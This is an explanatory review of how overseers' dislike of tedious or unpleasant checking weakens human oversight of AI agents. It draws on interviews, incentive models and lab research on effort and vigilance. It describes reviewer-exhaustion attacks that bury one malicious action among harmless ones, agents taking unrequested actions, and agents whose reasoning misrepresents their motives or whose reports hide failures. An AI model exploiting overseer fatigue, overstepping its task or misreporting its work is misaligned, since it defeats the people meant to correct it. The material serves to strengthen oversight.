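# How dislike of review work weakens human oversight of AI

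## What AI overseers do, and how dislike of the work could weaken it

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means having people, called overseers, check what an AI system produces or does, with the power to correct, reject or report it. Law and company policy rely on overseers. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, calls for people who can watch a high-risk system for anomalies, interpret its outputs and override it. But Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that such frameworks barely address whether anyone can realistically do this at every decision. Much of the checking is also unpleasant, eerie or tedious. If overseers respond by checking less, the safeguard weakens while still looking intact on paper.

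One common form of the work is clearing a queue of requests from an AI agent, a language model connected to software tools so that it can carry out a task in many steps. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated agent through a day of email, a trip to the airport and the tidying-up afterwards. Thirty-four of them had to allow or deny each of the 18 actions the agent proposed. Eleven actions served the tasks the user had set. The other seven were unrequested: phoning the airport, adding $12 of travel insurance, buying a $25 lounge pass, posting publicly that the user was travelling, permanently deleting an old timesheet, reading the user's bank transactions, and reading the user's private messages. These participants spent an average of 142 seconds on the whole queue,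 about eight seconds a request, and allowed roughly two in five of the unrequested actions.

Eight seconds is enough to read a sentence and click, so it isn't obvious that anything went wrong. One person may have allowed the insurance after reading the request and deciding it was a good idea, and another may have clicked because it was yet another box, but their approvals would look the same in a list.

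### The work itself

Companies commonly train language models on human judgements. Raters read two answers to the same request and pick the better one, while labellers tag outputs as, for example, accurate, rude or dangerous. A single comparison is usually harmless, but the work becomes tedious because raters make so many and the two answers may differ very little. Requests for an essay or a piece of code often have no single correct answer to check against, so a careful judgement looks the same as a random one.

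The material itself makes the work unpleasant for content moderators and red-teamers. A content moderator decides whether something posted online breaks a platform's rules. Software does much of the first sorting, so moderators also oversee a classifier. The cases that reach them can include killings and sexual abuse, and moderators have to watch at least part of a video to judge it. Red-teamers try to make an AI model produce harmful output so that its developers can fix the fault. They invent harmful requests, often in the voice of someone who would mean them, and read the result closely if the model complies. Red-teamers who do this well produce the distressing material they then have to read, and researchers now study their distress.

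Reading transcripts is stranger. A transcript records an agent's run, including its written reasoning, the tools it called, the plans it made and dropped, and its exchanges with other software. Mitchell and colleagues describe this record as dense, long and scattered across components. They also cite research in which agents' stated reasoning did not reflect what drove their actions, and in which agents' reports concealed failures. So a reader may be following a calm first-person explanation of something that happened for other reasons, which could reasonably be called eerie. That does not establish whether it puts readers off. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, most of whom never chose to look at an agent's reasoning while it worked. The few who did only glanced at it. But these developers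 mostly delegated small, quick tasks, which gave them little reason to watch. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a later survey of 115 practitioners, 67 percent said they check reasoning traces or logs. Both results can be true, since the survey item also covered reading after the fact and people tend to overstate how much they check.

Participants in Yan's experiment had the job of approving actions. A permission prompt asks a person to approve an action before the agent carries it out, and software developers can get hundreds of these prompts in a session. One of the 18 developers interviewed by Salerno and colleagues described reading and deciding on each request, and said, "This really is exhausting." Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a tool meant to save time. The prompts also make poor reading, since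 most of those in commercial use show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script. The request looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

Reviewing AI-written code takes longer and requires more skill. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they understood such code only superficially because they hadn't written it. One compared it to reading another person's handwriting. Another spent a long time working out how to change a font size. When a reviewer finds a fault and asks the agent to fix it, the agent may also alter other parts of the code, so the reviewer has to go through everything again. Despite the tedium, one of these developers reads and approves every line, because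 colleagues who make decisions about the wider system expect an exact account of how the code works.

### What counts as overseer aversion

Overseer aversion is doing less checking than one could because the checking is unpleasant, eerie or tedious. It includes only the part of the shortfall that comes from how the work feels. The phrase is a working label, not an established term.

Suppose a reviewer has one morning to review forty transcripts of violent role-play. The reviewer has enough time and alertness to read thirty of them properly, but reads only twenty. If the transcripts had been about gardening, equally long and equally likely to hide a fault, the reviewer would have read twenty-six. Aversion therefore accounts for six of the ten transcripts the reviewer could have read but didn't, and something else accounts for the other four. The remaining ten don't count, because the reviewer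 couldn't have read them properly even without the aversion.

The definition excludes several things that resemble aversion. One is a lack of information, as when a person approves a command because nobody could tell what it does. Another is setting priorities, as when a developer skims requests to read a file but slows down for requests to delete one. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 77 percent of the respondents who answered this part said they take more care over requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. The definition also excludes overseers who hate the work but do it thoroughly, because the check still happens, although hating the work is a serious matter for their health.

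### Four rival explanations

People check less than they could, or than they should, for other reasons, and each reason calls for a different remedy.

After making enough decisions, overseers tire and their attention drops whether or not they mind the task, so they can try hard and still miss things. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article about the company's coding agent, uses the term "approval fatigue" for cases where people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. The name is a little misleading, because the lapse could come from exhaustion, boredom or habituation (the weakening of a response to something met many times).

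Overseers themselves often attribute weak review to too little time or reward. Tate and Yang, in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, report from an industry panel in New Zealand that a person with an AI tool can produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, while the expert who must vouch for it needs hours. Sometimes the expert has to "let it go". *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) takes its title from an Anthropic employee's description of managing several agents at once. By Anthropic's own count, even non-technical staff would need about half the working week to read everything their agents write, so someone who reads half of it may have run out of time. In the same count, agents spent 80 percent of their session time waiting for a human. That figure is weaker than it sounds because, as Neely (2026) objects in *Human oversight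 wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*, it includes the hours after the human goes home for the night.

Checking less is sensible when trust is justified, as when a system has done a kind of task correctly hundreds of times and a mistake would be easy to undo. Some of the developers Salerno and colleagues interviewed relax when the agent runs inside a sandbox, a sealed-off workspace that limits the damage it can do. One person Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed is happy to let an agent "run wild" on a throwaway prototype.

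Trust in an AI is unjustified when the AI's record doesn't support it. Psychologists study this as automation bias. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took a fluent style or the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. Tate and Yang expect a similar problem when expert reviewers resign and junior colleagues replace them, because the juniors are more willing to believe the machine and sign off.

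The explanations make different predictions about where checking falls off and what brings it back.

| Explanation | Checking falls most on | Checking recovers when |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer aversion | the nastiest, eeriest or dullest items, even with time and pay held fixed | the item becomes less unpleasant to check, though checking it takes just as long |
| Tiredness | whatever comes late in a long session, pleasant or not | the overseer rests |
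| Too little time or reward | items that take longest for the least credit | deadlines loosen, or careful checking pays |
| Justified trust | tasks at which the system rarely errs, or where errors cost little | the system starts making mistakes, or the stakes rise |
| Unjustified trust | outputs that look confident and polished, whether right or wrong | the overseer has to commit to a judgement before seeing the machine's |

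Trusting and averse overseers also differ in what they believe. A trusting overseer skips the check because it seems unnecessary, while an averse one may suspect that something is wrong on the next page and still not read it.

In ordinary work, several possible causes of careless checking occur together. The dullest requests are usually the routine ones, where the agent's record is best, and they pile up at the end of a long session. A third of the survey respondents who answered the question told Salerno and colleagues that they had become less careful about permission requests over time. Growing boredom could explain that answer, but so could habituation or a run of good results. The complaint about clicking every ten seconds is partly about tedium and partly about speed. Interviews of this kind can establish that people dislike the work, but not that the dislike makes them cut their checks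 short. To test that, researchers would have to give overseers items that match in length, pay and risk and differ only in how unpleasant they are to check, and place those items at random through the session.

### Why shortcuts leave no trace

Taking a shortcut means skipping or skimming a required check, or recording it as done when it was not. When an overseer approves a request, the system typically stores the decision and the time, but not whether anyone read the request. Financial auditors call the same problem premature sign-off, which means recording an audit step as complete when nobody performed it.

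Results don't reveal the shortcut either, because most items are fine. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 999 and a person who clicks through everything approves all 1,000, so their approval rates differ by a tenth of a percentage point. A high approval rate therefore means little by itself. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) interprets its users' 97 percent approval rate as a sign that many approve by reflex, while granting that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The inference may well be right, but it needs other evidence to support it.

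Asking the overseers doesn't reliably show whether oversight is working either. Yan's participants reported high control under all three permission systems in the experiment, including the one that let the most unrequested actions through. For managers, Neely writes, the problem is that a safeguard that depends on sustained attention can degrade without the decline ever appearing in a compliance report.

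Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking indirect signs, such as review times that shrink while approval rates stay level, or that fail to grow as the agent's work becomes more complicated. A reviewer who has simply become quicker would also show the first sign. Planting known faults among the real items gives more direct evidence, because missing one shows that the check failed. All such monitoring is also surveillance of workers, and people who know they are being timed can learn to wait a few seconds before clicking.

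Unnoticed shortcuts in review might do damage beyond the errors they miss, because developers use people's approvals and ratings to train and evaluate later versions of a system. Mitchell and colleagues argue that if a worn-out overseer accepts whatever reads smoothly, and the developer counts the acceptance as success, training will favour outputs that are easy to accept without careful checking. They describe this feedback loop as a possibility and do not measure it.

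### Where the evidence comes from

Direct evidence about people overseeing AI agents is recent. Dhanorkar and colleagues held their interviews in July and August 2025, Salerno and colleagues held theirs between June and August 2026, and Yan recruited participants on two days in August 2026. The interview samples are small, and 12 of the 17 developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed worked for Microsoft, as did the researchers. None of the three studies varied how unpleasant the work was while holding time and pay constant.

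Much of the remaining evidence comes from other trades, such as inspection, baggage screening and auditing, and from laboratory tasks that imitate them. These share the most important features of AI oversight: faults are rare, the work is repetitive, and the employer sees a completed form whether or not anyone checked the work. The problem is probably worse for AI because the person approving an agent's command is usually also the agent's user, as Mitchell and colleagues stress, and wants the command to run, whereas a baggage screener has no personal use for the contents of a suitcase.

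## Models of the cost of checking

Economists treat checking as a trade-off between the burden of each extra bit of attention and what the overseer gains from it. A sensible overseer stops when the next bit isn't worth it. These models leave out most of psychology and can't show that real overseers cut their checks short, but they do show how large an incentive would make up for a given amount of dislike, and why some kinds of pay would never be enough.

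### Paying for accuracy

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) models a worker who labels data with the help of an AI, whose suggested answers are wrong with probability p. The worker chooses a level of effort, e, from 0 (submit the suggestion unread) to 1 (check it perfectly). When the suggestion is wrong, the worker corrects it with probability q(e), which rises with effort but with diminishing returns. The burden of effort on the worker is c(e), and each increase in effort adds more burden than the last. A wrong answer gets through only when the AI errs and the worker misses the error, which happens with probability p × (1 − q(e)). The employer can find out whether answers are right but can't observe the worker's effort.

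Suppose the employer pays a reward R for each correct answer. Looking harder changes the result only on the fraction p of items where the AI was wrong. If p falls to a tenth of its earlier value, R has to rise tenfold to buy the same effort. Yet the employer pays R on almost every item, including those the AI got right without help. Yin and colleagues prove that for a risk-neutral worker, one who values a gamble at its average payout, any linear scheme like this costs at least C/p per item, where C is a constant that depends on how much effort the employer wants.

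Suppose a worker who checks with effort e catches a share q(e) = e of the AI's errors, and c(e) = e²/2 measures how much the worker dislikes that effort. If the AI is wrong with probability p and the worker receives R when the final output is correct, the worker's expected gain is R(1 − p + pe) − e²/2, which is largest at e = pR. For the worker to choose effort of 0.5, which catches half the errors, R must be 5 when the AI is wrong one time in ten and 500 when it is wrong one time in a thousand. The worker dislikes the effort equally in both cases, since c(0.5) = 0.125.

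An employer could instead pay little for ordinary accuracy and a great deal for near-perfection, which is cheaper because only the top of the pay scale has to be steep. But the slope must still grow in proportion to 1/p as accuracy approaches 100 percent, and adding up that slope gives a logarithm. The general theorem therefore sets the minimum for a risk-neutral worker at C × log(1/p). This minimum triples as p falls from 0.1 to 0.001, while 1/p rises a hundredfold, but it still grows without limit as p approaches zero. The theorem also covers random spot checks of finished work and bonuses for agreeing with other workers, since both reward only accuracy.

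Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School found the original version of this result in 2025 and named it the human–AI contracting paradox. According to Knowledge at Wharton's summary, they concluded that a company may rationally limit its use of advanced AI, choose a less reliable system that keeps people alert, or drop the oversight and accept occasional failures. Accepting failures is sometimes reasonable. If a missed error costs the employer V, effort in the example above is worth pV, so effort of 0.5 at p = 0.001 makes sense only if a miss costs at least 500. The paradox matters when errors are both rare and very expensive.

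The theorems also assume that pay can't be negative and that a single pay schedule has to work at every error rate. An employer might get around both assumptions. In the example, a fine of 500 for each wrong answer would produce the same effort at p = 0.001 as a reward of 500 for each right one, and the average fine would be only 0.25 an item. An employer who knew that p was 0.001 could instead offer one prize of about 824 for a flawless batch of 1,000 items, which would also produce effort of 0.5, at an average cost of 0.5 an item. But a worker making that effort would lose the prize about four times in ten. Someone would also have to find the wrong answers afterwards, which is the overseer's job.

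AI can raise the pay needed to get careful work, even if the AI doesn't become more accurate. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) models a worker who chooses between careful and merely adequate work. AI makes adequate work much easier but careful work only slightly easier. To get careful work, the firm must pay at least the difference in effort cost divided by the chance that adequate work fails. AI widens that difference, so the firm may settle for a low-paid job done adequately, even when careful work would create more value overall.

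### Planted test items

An employer who plants known faults to detect missed checks can also use them to reward checking. Yin and colleagues call these planted items sentinel tasks and use them so that the reward doesn't depend on the AI's own mistakes. On a randomly chosen share ρ of items, the employer replaces the AI's suggestion with one known to be wrong, and pays a bonus b if the worker corrects it. The worker chooses effort e without knowing which items these are. With the same q and c as before, the expected gain from effort is ρbe − e²/2, which is largest at e = ρb, regardless of the error rate p. For example, planting faults in 5 percent of items with a bonus of 10 produces effort of 0.5.

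The table compares the two schemes' cost per real AI error the worker catches, with effort at 0.5 throughout. It excludes base pay and the cost of making the planted items.

| AI error rate p | Reward needed per correct answer | Cost per real error caught, paying for accuracy | Cost per real error caught, with planted items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 95 | about 5 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 9,950 | about 53 |
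| 0.001 | 500 | 999,500 | about 526 |

Real errors still cost more to catch as they get rarer, because the worker has to check more items to find one, but the bonus stays at 0.25 per item. Yin and colleagues' scheme reduced the budget needed for an estimate of a given precision by about 80 percent on survey data and about 70 percent on protein data. Simulated workers who followed the model's equations did the checking, so these savings confirm the arithmetic but don't show how real people would behave.

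Designers of blockchains, shared ledgers whose users check one another's entries, had already run into the same problem, which they call the verifier's dilemma. Checking is wasted effort if nobody cheats, but cheating becomes profitable once everybody stops checking. Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024), in *It Takes Two*, prove that if checking has any cost and a checker can report only success or failure, no payment scheme can make constant honesty the best choice for both sides. When cheating is rare enough, a bounded reward for catching it doesn't, on average, cover the cost of checking.

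Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017) point out in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* that paying people to check doesn't ensure that they check properly, and that a reward for finding errors motivates only those who expect to find some. Their system therefore occasionally pays participants to submit wrong answers on purpose. It also penalises false alarms. Planted items work for permission prompts only with a similar penalty for wrong denials, because a person who can only allow or deny an agent's action could otherwise collect every bonus by denying everything unread. Yin and colleagues' worker can't do this, because the worker has to supply the right answer.

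### Adding discomfort

Yin and colleagues' model has no term for how the work feels. One way to include it is to subtract d × e for discomfort, so that an overseer who looks twice as hard suffers twice as much. This extension isn't in their paper, and the values of d are invented for illustration. The overseer now gains ρbe − e²/2 − de, which is largest at e = ρb − d.

With ρ = 0.05, b = 10 and d = 0.2, effort falls from 0.5 to 0.3. To restore it, the employer must raise the bonus to 14, which increases the average bonus paid per item from 0.25 to 0.35. Once d reaches ρb, here 0.5, the overseer does no checking. This qualifies one of Yin and colleagues' theorems, which guarantees some effort under their scheme. The guarantee holds in their example because the first moment of checking is almost no burden, but a small bonus may produce no effort if that moment is already unpleasant.

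Discomfort needn't grow steadily with effort. A moderator who has to judge a violent video may suffer most on opening it. In the example without d, an overseer who checks at 0.5 is 0.125 better off than one who doesn't check. A one-off discomfort of 0.12 on opening the item would therefore leave the level of checking unchanged, while 0.13 would end checking altogether. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, find similar jumps for a different reason. In their model, a tiny difference in skill at spotting errors can decide whether a rational worker checks the AI's output or accepts it unread. Discomfort that the overseer feels however carefully they check, such as from seeing the image on screen, has no effect on effort in the example. It only makes people less willing to take the job.

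An overseer might stop at an effort of 0.3 because of discomfort, or because checking is slower than usual and each unit of effort costs two-thirds more. Lowering the bonus to 4 would distinguish the two cases, since the slow overseer would still put in 0.12, while the one with discomfort of 0.2 would stop entirely. Some people enjoy checking, which makes their discomfort, d, negative. Gans's *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation* models workers who give unpaid time to tasks they like. With d = −0.2, an overseer would check at 0.2 for no bonus and at 0.7 for the original one.

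Another cost arises only when the overseer finds something. Reporting a fault might start an argument with the team that built the system, or mean an hour of paperwork. If each report costs the overseer f, finding a planted item is worth b − f instead of b. Ignoring the rare real faults, effort becomes roughly ρ(b − f), as if the bonus had been cut by f. With b = 10 and f = 4, effort is 0.3 again, even though the checking itself is not unpleasant. The employer could waive the paperwork for planted items, and in the model effort would recover. But an overseer who then found a fault and guessed that it was real would gain nothing by reporting it.

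### Attention that runs out

These overseers choose to check less, so a bigger bonus can persuade them to check more. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models a reviewer who misses dangerous actions because of workload rather than choice. The reviewer approves or rejects an AI agent's actions and catches every dangerous one until the number of requests reaches a capacity, C. Each request after that lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20 percent. With C = 25, the chance is 80 percent at the 35th request and reaches the minimum at the 65th.

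An automatic guard scores the risk of each action and selects which ones to send to the reviewer. If it sends too few, it lets dangerous actions through itself, and if it sends too many, the reviewer tires and approves dangerous ones. Turan simulated this with 125 hand-labelled actions, most of which were ambiguous, disguised or misleadingly alarming. With a reviewer capacity of 25, sending every action to the reviewer let 57 percent of the dangerous ones through, while the best setting sent 64 percent of all actions and let 42 percent of the dangerous ones through. With a capacity of 50, sending every action let 39 percent of the dangerous ones through, and the best setting sent 72 percent of all actions and let 22 percent of the dangerous ones through.

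An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones. A cautious guard that sends the reviewer 88 percent of routine actions would send 44 of these before the malicious one. The malicious action would then arrive 20 requests past the reviewer's capacity and have a 40 percent chance of approval. A guard that sends only 26 percent of routine actions would keep the reviewer within capacity, and the attack would fail.

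Turan acknowledges that the fatigue curve is an assumption, not a measurement, and that the advantage of sending fewer requests follows from it. The curve overestimates reviewers at the start, since real ones make mistakes even when fresh, and underestimates them later, since rest never restores attention in the model. More importantly, every request tires the reviewer equally, whether it concerns a spreadsheet or a violent threat, so the model captures tiredness but not aversion. One could count unpleasant requests double, but no data would support that number.

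Better AI doesn't necessarily relieve a reviewer with limited attention. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of a review agency that receives three times as many applications because applicants use AI. Better screening halves the agency's error rate, but harmful approvals still rise by half. The paper adds that rarer errors may be harder to find, since inspectors tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

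### Not wanting to know

Both kinds of model assume that an overseer would be glad to learn of a fault if doing so took no effort or money. Economists who study information avoidance question this. *Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017) defines the term to cover only people who know that the information exists and would avoid it even if getting it took no effort or money. An overseer who skims a dull log to save attention for something more useful isn't avoiding information in this sense.

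People sometimes pay to stay ignorant. In an experiment that Golman and colleagues describe, 5 percent of participants gave up $10 to avoid learning the result of a test for one herpes virus, and 16 percent did so for a second virus that they considered more serious. People also avoid facts that would oblige them to act. In another experiment, participants chose between two ways of dividing money and could find out, free and in private, how the choice would affect someone else. Only 56 percent did, and participants chose the selfish option more often in this version than when the experimenters showed everyone the consequences.

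An overseer who half expects a fault in the next transcript, and knows that finding it will delay a launch, is in a similar position. In the incentive models, an overseer rewarded for finding errors has more reason to look as their suspicion grows, whereas information avoidance can get worse. Golman and colleagues cite research in which women whose breast cancer symptoms were getting worse waited longer to see a doctor than women whose symptoms were stable or fading. But people are much more willing to risk bad news when they can do something about it. In one study that Golman and colleagues review, 33 to 47 percent of people were willing to take a test for a condition with no treatment, compared with 80 to 93 percent when there was a treatment.

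These findings concern people's own health, money and conscience, whereas a fault in an AI's output threatens the overseer personally only if blame, guilt or extra work follows. Disgust differs because a violent image is unpleasant to look at even when the overseer already knows what it shows, so in the extended model disgust belongs in d.

### How far the assumptions hold

Real employers don't know exactly how much their staff dislike checking or value a bonus. Yin and colleagues tested the effect of this uncertainty by giving their simulated workers between a quarter and three-quarters of the expected response to the bonus. In the worked example, effort would then lie between 0.125 and 0.375, which is lower than planned but always above zero. But their test multiplies effort by a fraction, while discomfort subtracts from it. Adding a discomfort of d = 0.2 would reduce effort to zero in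 three of every ten cases, so their scheme is less robust for unpleasant work than their results suggest.

There is some evidence that people put in less effort when the AI is good. Collins's *Human-AI collaboration* summarises an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a better AI spent less time on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly. But this could just as easily come from trust as from a calculation about pay.

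Overseers also have to guess how often the AI is wrong. When they are paid for accuracy, someone who believes the error rate p is half its true value puts in half the intended effort. In the model in Qi and Wang (2026), *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, people who overrate an AI reduce their effort so much that, over some range, a more capable system produces worse joint results. People who underrate it still benefit from improvements, but more slowly. Those who overrate it may also have trouble correcting their mistake, because once they stop checking, they no longer see the AI's errors.

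Planted items remove the need to know p, but the overseer has to believe in ρ. An overseer who has never come across a planted item may reasonably doubt that any exist, and one who can recognise them will check only those. *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (2023) raises this second problem for blockchains, where checkers may look only at the work of certain participants if those are the only ones known to make deliberate mistakes. Large bonuses make the problem worse, and Teutsch and Reitwießner call the attraction of these bonuses the "Achilles' heel" of their system.

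Yin and colleagues recommend planting real mistakes from the AI's past work, since these look like any other output. They also show that partial recognition of planted items weakens the incentive but does not eliminate it. The incentive depends on how likely an overseer thinks it is that an ordinary-looking item was planted. If that belief is 80 percent of the true rate, effort in the example falls from 0.5 to 0.4, or from 0.3 to 0.2 with discomfort included. If an employer planted faults only in mild material to spare staff, overseers would eventually notice that the disturbing items were never tests, and the bonus would no longer motivate them to do the checks they most wanted to skip.

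Many people who approve AI agents' actions have no employer paying them a bonus for doing it well. If a bad action would cause the user a loss of L, effort in the example is pL − d, where p is the probability of a bad action and d is the user's dislike of checking. Effort therefore falls as the agent improves, and it reaches zero while some risk remains. When only the user would be harmed, part of that decline is a sensible response to a better tool. If the agent is handling other people's records or money, the user may have much less to lose than those people do.

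## Laboratory experiments on boredom, effort and rare targets

In experiments, people tend to avoid mentally demanding work that they are able to do, even when avoiding it saves them no time, though this preference is moderate and small payments can offset it. The evidence that people avoid such work when it is dull is weaker. In experiments on rare targets, an unwilling observer can be hard to distinguish from one who is tired, distracted or not expecting to find anything.

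### Choosing the easier task

In *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand*, Kool, McGuire and colleagues (2010) had 43 people each draw 500 cards on a screen, choosing between two decks each time. Every card showed a coloured number. If it was blue, the participant said whether it was less than five, and if it was purple, whether it was even. In one deck, the colour matched the previous card's 90 percent of the time, so the participant could usually keep answering the same question. In the other, it matched only 10 percent of the time, so the participant usually had to switch questions, which takes mental effort. Nobody told the participants about this difference, but they chose the easier deck on 68 percent of draws.

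Participants believed the session would last an hour whatever they chose, so they weren't picking the easier deck to leave early. They also weren't just avoiding mistakes, because fourteen of them made mistakes at a higher rate on the easier deck and still chose it 80 percent of the time. Twelve said they had never noticed any difference between the decks but chose the easier one 71 percent of the time.

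Another of Kool and colleagues' experiments is closer to oversight because the participants checked answers. Sixteen people marked completed subtractions as right or wrong, and half of the answers were off by one or two. They could choose between problems that required carrying a digit, such as 52 − 17, and problems that didn't, such as 57 − 12. They chose the easier kind 73 percent of the time, although they judged 93 percent of the harder ones correctly, nearly the same accuracy as on the easier ones. An overseer with the same preference might put off complicated items, even if they check carefully the ones they do review.

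Money reduced the avoidance. In a game where players filled or cleared a board, the board sometimes changed suddenly so that they could finish sooner by switching goals. Unpaid players chose the slower goal 43 percent of the time after such a change, compared with 34 percent at the start of a game, when they had no goal to switch from. Among players who earned money for each finished game, the figures were 32 and 30 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Paying one cent a game worked about as well as paying ten. In the model with discomfort, paid players would have a very small value of d.

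The basic result has held up in a much larger sample. In *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance*, 811 people chose the easier option 65 percent of the time. Those with higher IQs avoided effort slightly more, so low ability alone doesn't explain the avoidance. But the size of the preference depends on the task. In *Investigating an effort avoidance account of attentional strategy choice*, people avoided a visual quantity-judgment task on 87 percent of trials. In *The roles of intrinsic motivation and capability-related factors in cognitive effort-based decision-making*, people were close to indifferent when the two options were similar in difficulty, and some preferred the harder one.

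These experiments provide little evidence about tedium, because Kool and colleagues' easier deck was also the more monotonous one. Participants who chose it answered the same question repeatedly, so they were accepting repetition to avoid effort. This is relevant to permission prompts because clicking "approve" without reading is both repetitive and easy.

### How effort feels

People might choose easy tasks without finding hard ones unpleasant. *The Unpleasantness of Thinking* (David, Vassena and Bijleveld, 2024) looked at feelings directly, combining 170 studies with 358 tasks and 4,670 people. All the studies used the NASA Task Load Index, a short workload questionnaire that asks people how hard they had to work and, in a separate item, how insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed and annoyed they felt. On a scale of 0 to 100, tasks with an average effort rating one point higher were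 rated, on average, 0.85 points higher for these negative feelings. The average rating for negative feelings was only about 35, so most of the tasks weren't very unpleasant.

Bad feelings rose with effort about as steeply for repetitive tasks as for varied ones. Repetitive tasks could still have felt worse overall, which this comparison didn't test. David and colleagues conclude that mental effort is inherently aversive, but their data are correlations between task averages, and a task that people keep failing could score high on both effort and bad feelings. The slope barely changed when they controlled for ten features of the tasks and participants, but how often people failed wasn't one of them.

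A published commentary, *Is thinking inherently unpleasant?* (2026), objects that the effort item measures how difficult a task is, not how intensely people think, and that the studies may not have included thinking that people chose to do for themselves. The second objection matters less for oversight, which is usually assigned. *Dissociations between data-driven and goal-driven effort reports* supports distinguishing assigned from chosen thinking, because effort was associated with bad feelings when a task demanded it and with good feelings when people chose to give it. A reviewer who looks for faults out of curiosity may therefore enjoy work that a colleague with a quota dislikes.

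*Mental effort and discomfort* had people repeatedly rate their effort and discomfort during a demanding memory task. Their effort ratings tended to fall as the task went on, while their discomfort ratings tended to rise. Discomfort predicted whether they were willing to do the task again, but effort did not. This is some reason to give discomfort its own term in a model of checking, as the extended model does. It also complicates the test for tiredness, because checking that gets worse late in a session could reflect growing dislike rather than tiredness. Psychologists don't agree on why people dislike exerting effort, according to a review by Otto (2026).

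### Boredom and electric shocks

The most famous evidence on boredom is *Just think* (2014), in which Timothy Wilson's group reported 11 studies. Participants spent 6 to 15 minutes alone in a room with nothing to do but think, and most didn't enjoy it. *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure* (Eder, Maas and colleagues, 2022) describes one of these studies, in which 55 students first tried a mild electric shock. Forty-two of them said they would pay to avoid another. Each student then sat alone for 15 minutes with a button that delivered the same shock. Twenty-five pressed it at least once, including 71 percent of the men and 26 percent of the women. Most of the 25 pressed it once or twice, but one pressed it 119 times and another 190 times.

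Wilson's group concluded that being alone with one's thoughts was unpleasant enough to make a shock preferable. A critique, *Is thinking really aversive?*, points out that 57 percent never took a shock and only 17 percent took more than two. These figures appear to cover only the 42 who would have paid to avoid a shock. Since a shock lasts a second or two, nearly everyone spent nearly all the time just thinking. In *Would you fund this movie?*, Wilson, Gilbert and colleagues (2014) replied that they had expected people to enjoy thinking, and that people didn't enjoy it much even with time to prepare their topics. The reply is a fair defence of the enjoyment ratings, but it doesn't explain the shocks. Students who shocked themselves didn't rate the period as more boring than the others did, and in interviews most said they were interested in what the shock felt like.

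Eder and colleagues tested the curiosity explanation by letting 70 people choose between four buttons that gave a familiar, weaker, stronger or random shock. Someone who only wanted a distraction from thinking could have used the weaker one. Sixty-two people shocked themselves, and most of them tried every button. On average they rated the 15 minutes as slightly pleasant. People who were more bored pressed more often, with a correlation of about 0.3, so boredom probably played some part. But across four experiments with 254 people, Eder and colleagues concluded that curiosity better explained much of the behaviour.

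The participants also had no work to neglect. At most, the experiments suggest that bored people will try whatever is within reach. The participants had an electrode, while an overseer is more likely to have a phone. An overseer who looks at a phone between items may still check every item.

### Falling attention on a long watch

In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth devised a clock test to study why radar operators missed signals late in a watch. A pointer moved one small step around a blank dial each second. Occasionally it took a double step, and the participant had to press a key. Over a two-hour watch, participants missed about 16 percent of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that. Psychologists call this fall in detection the vigilance decrement.

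Researchers still dispute why performance declines during vigilance tasks. One explanation is that sustained attention uses up a limited mental resource faster than the watcher can restore it. People do rate these tasks as demanding and stressful, even though little happens in them. A second explanation is that monotony makes the mind wander. A more recent one is that people reasonably shift their effort elsewhere, because attention has other uses and a task with few signals gives them little reason to keep watching closely. Only this last explanation makes the decline something like a choice, and so potentially a form of aversion, although the watcher may not be aware of choosing.

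Mackworth found that the decline largely disappeared when participants heard after each signal whether they had caught or missed it. A simple exhaustion account doesn't easily explain this result, because feedback doesn't supply more of a mental resource. The other two accounts do, because feedback breaks the monotony and gives people a reason to try. Feedback could also have improved participants' ability by showing them what a double step looked like. Part of a decline may also be unrelated to attention, since watchers who learn that signals are rare become less ready to report one.

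The result of Mackworth's clock test applies more directly to someone watching an agent work live, with only a few seconds to stop it, than to someone reviewing a transcript or a permission prompt. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that signals in vigilance experiments disappear quickly, whereas a screening image stays in view until the examiner moves on. A large mammography trial found no vigilance decrement. Transcripts and permission prompts also stay on the screen, so an overseer whose attention lapses can reread them.

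### Why people miss rare targets

People can miss rare targets even with unlimited time to look. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in 2005 by asking volunteers to search cluttered pictures for tools. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only one picture in a hundred did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists have since found this low-prevalence effect in searches for letters, road hazards, weapons in baggage and cancers in medical images.

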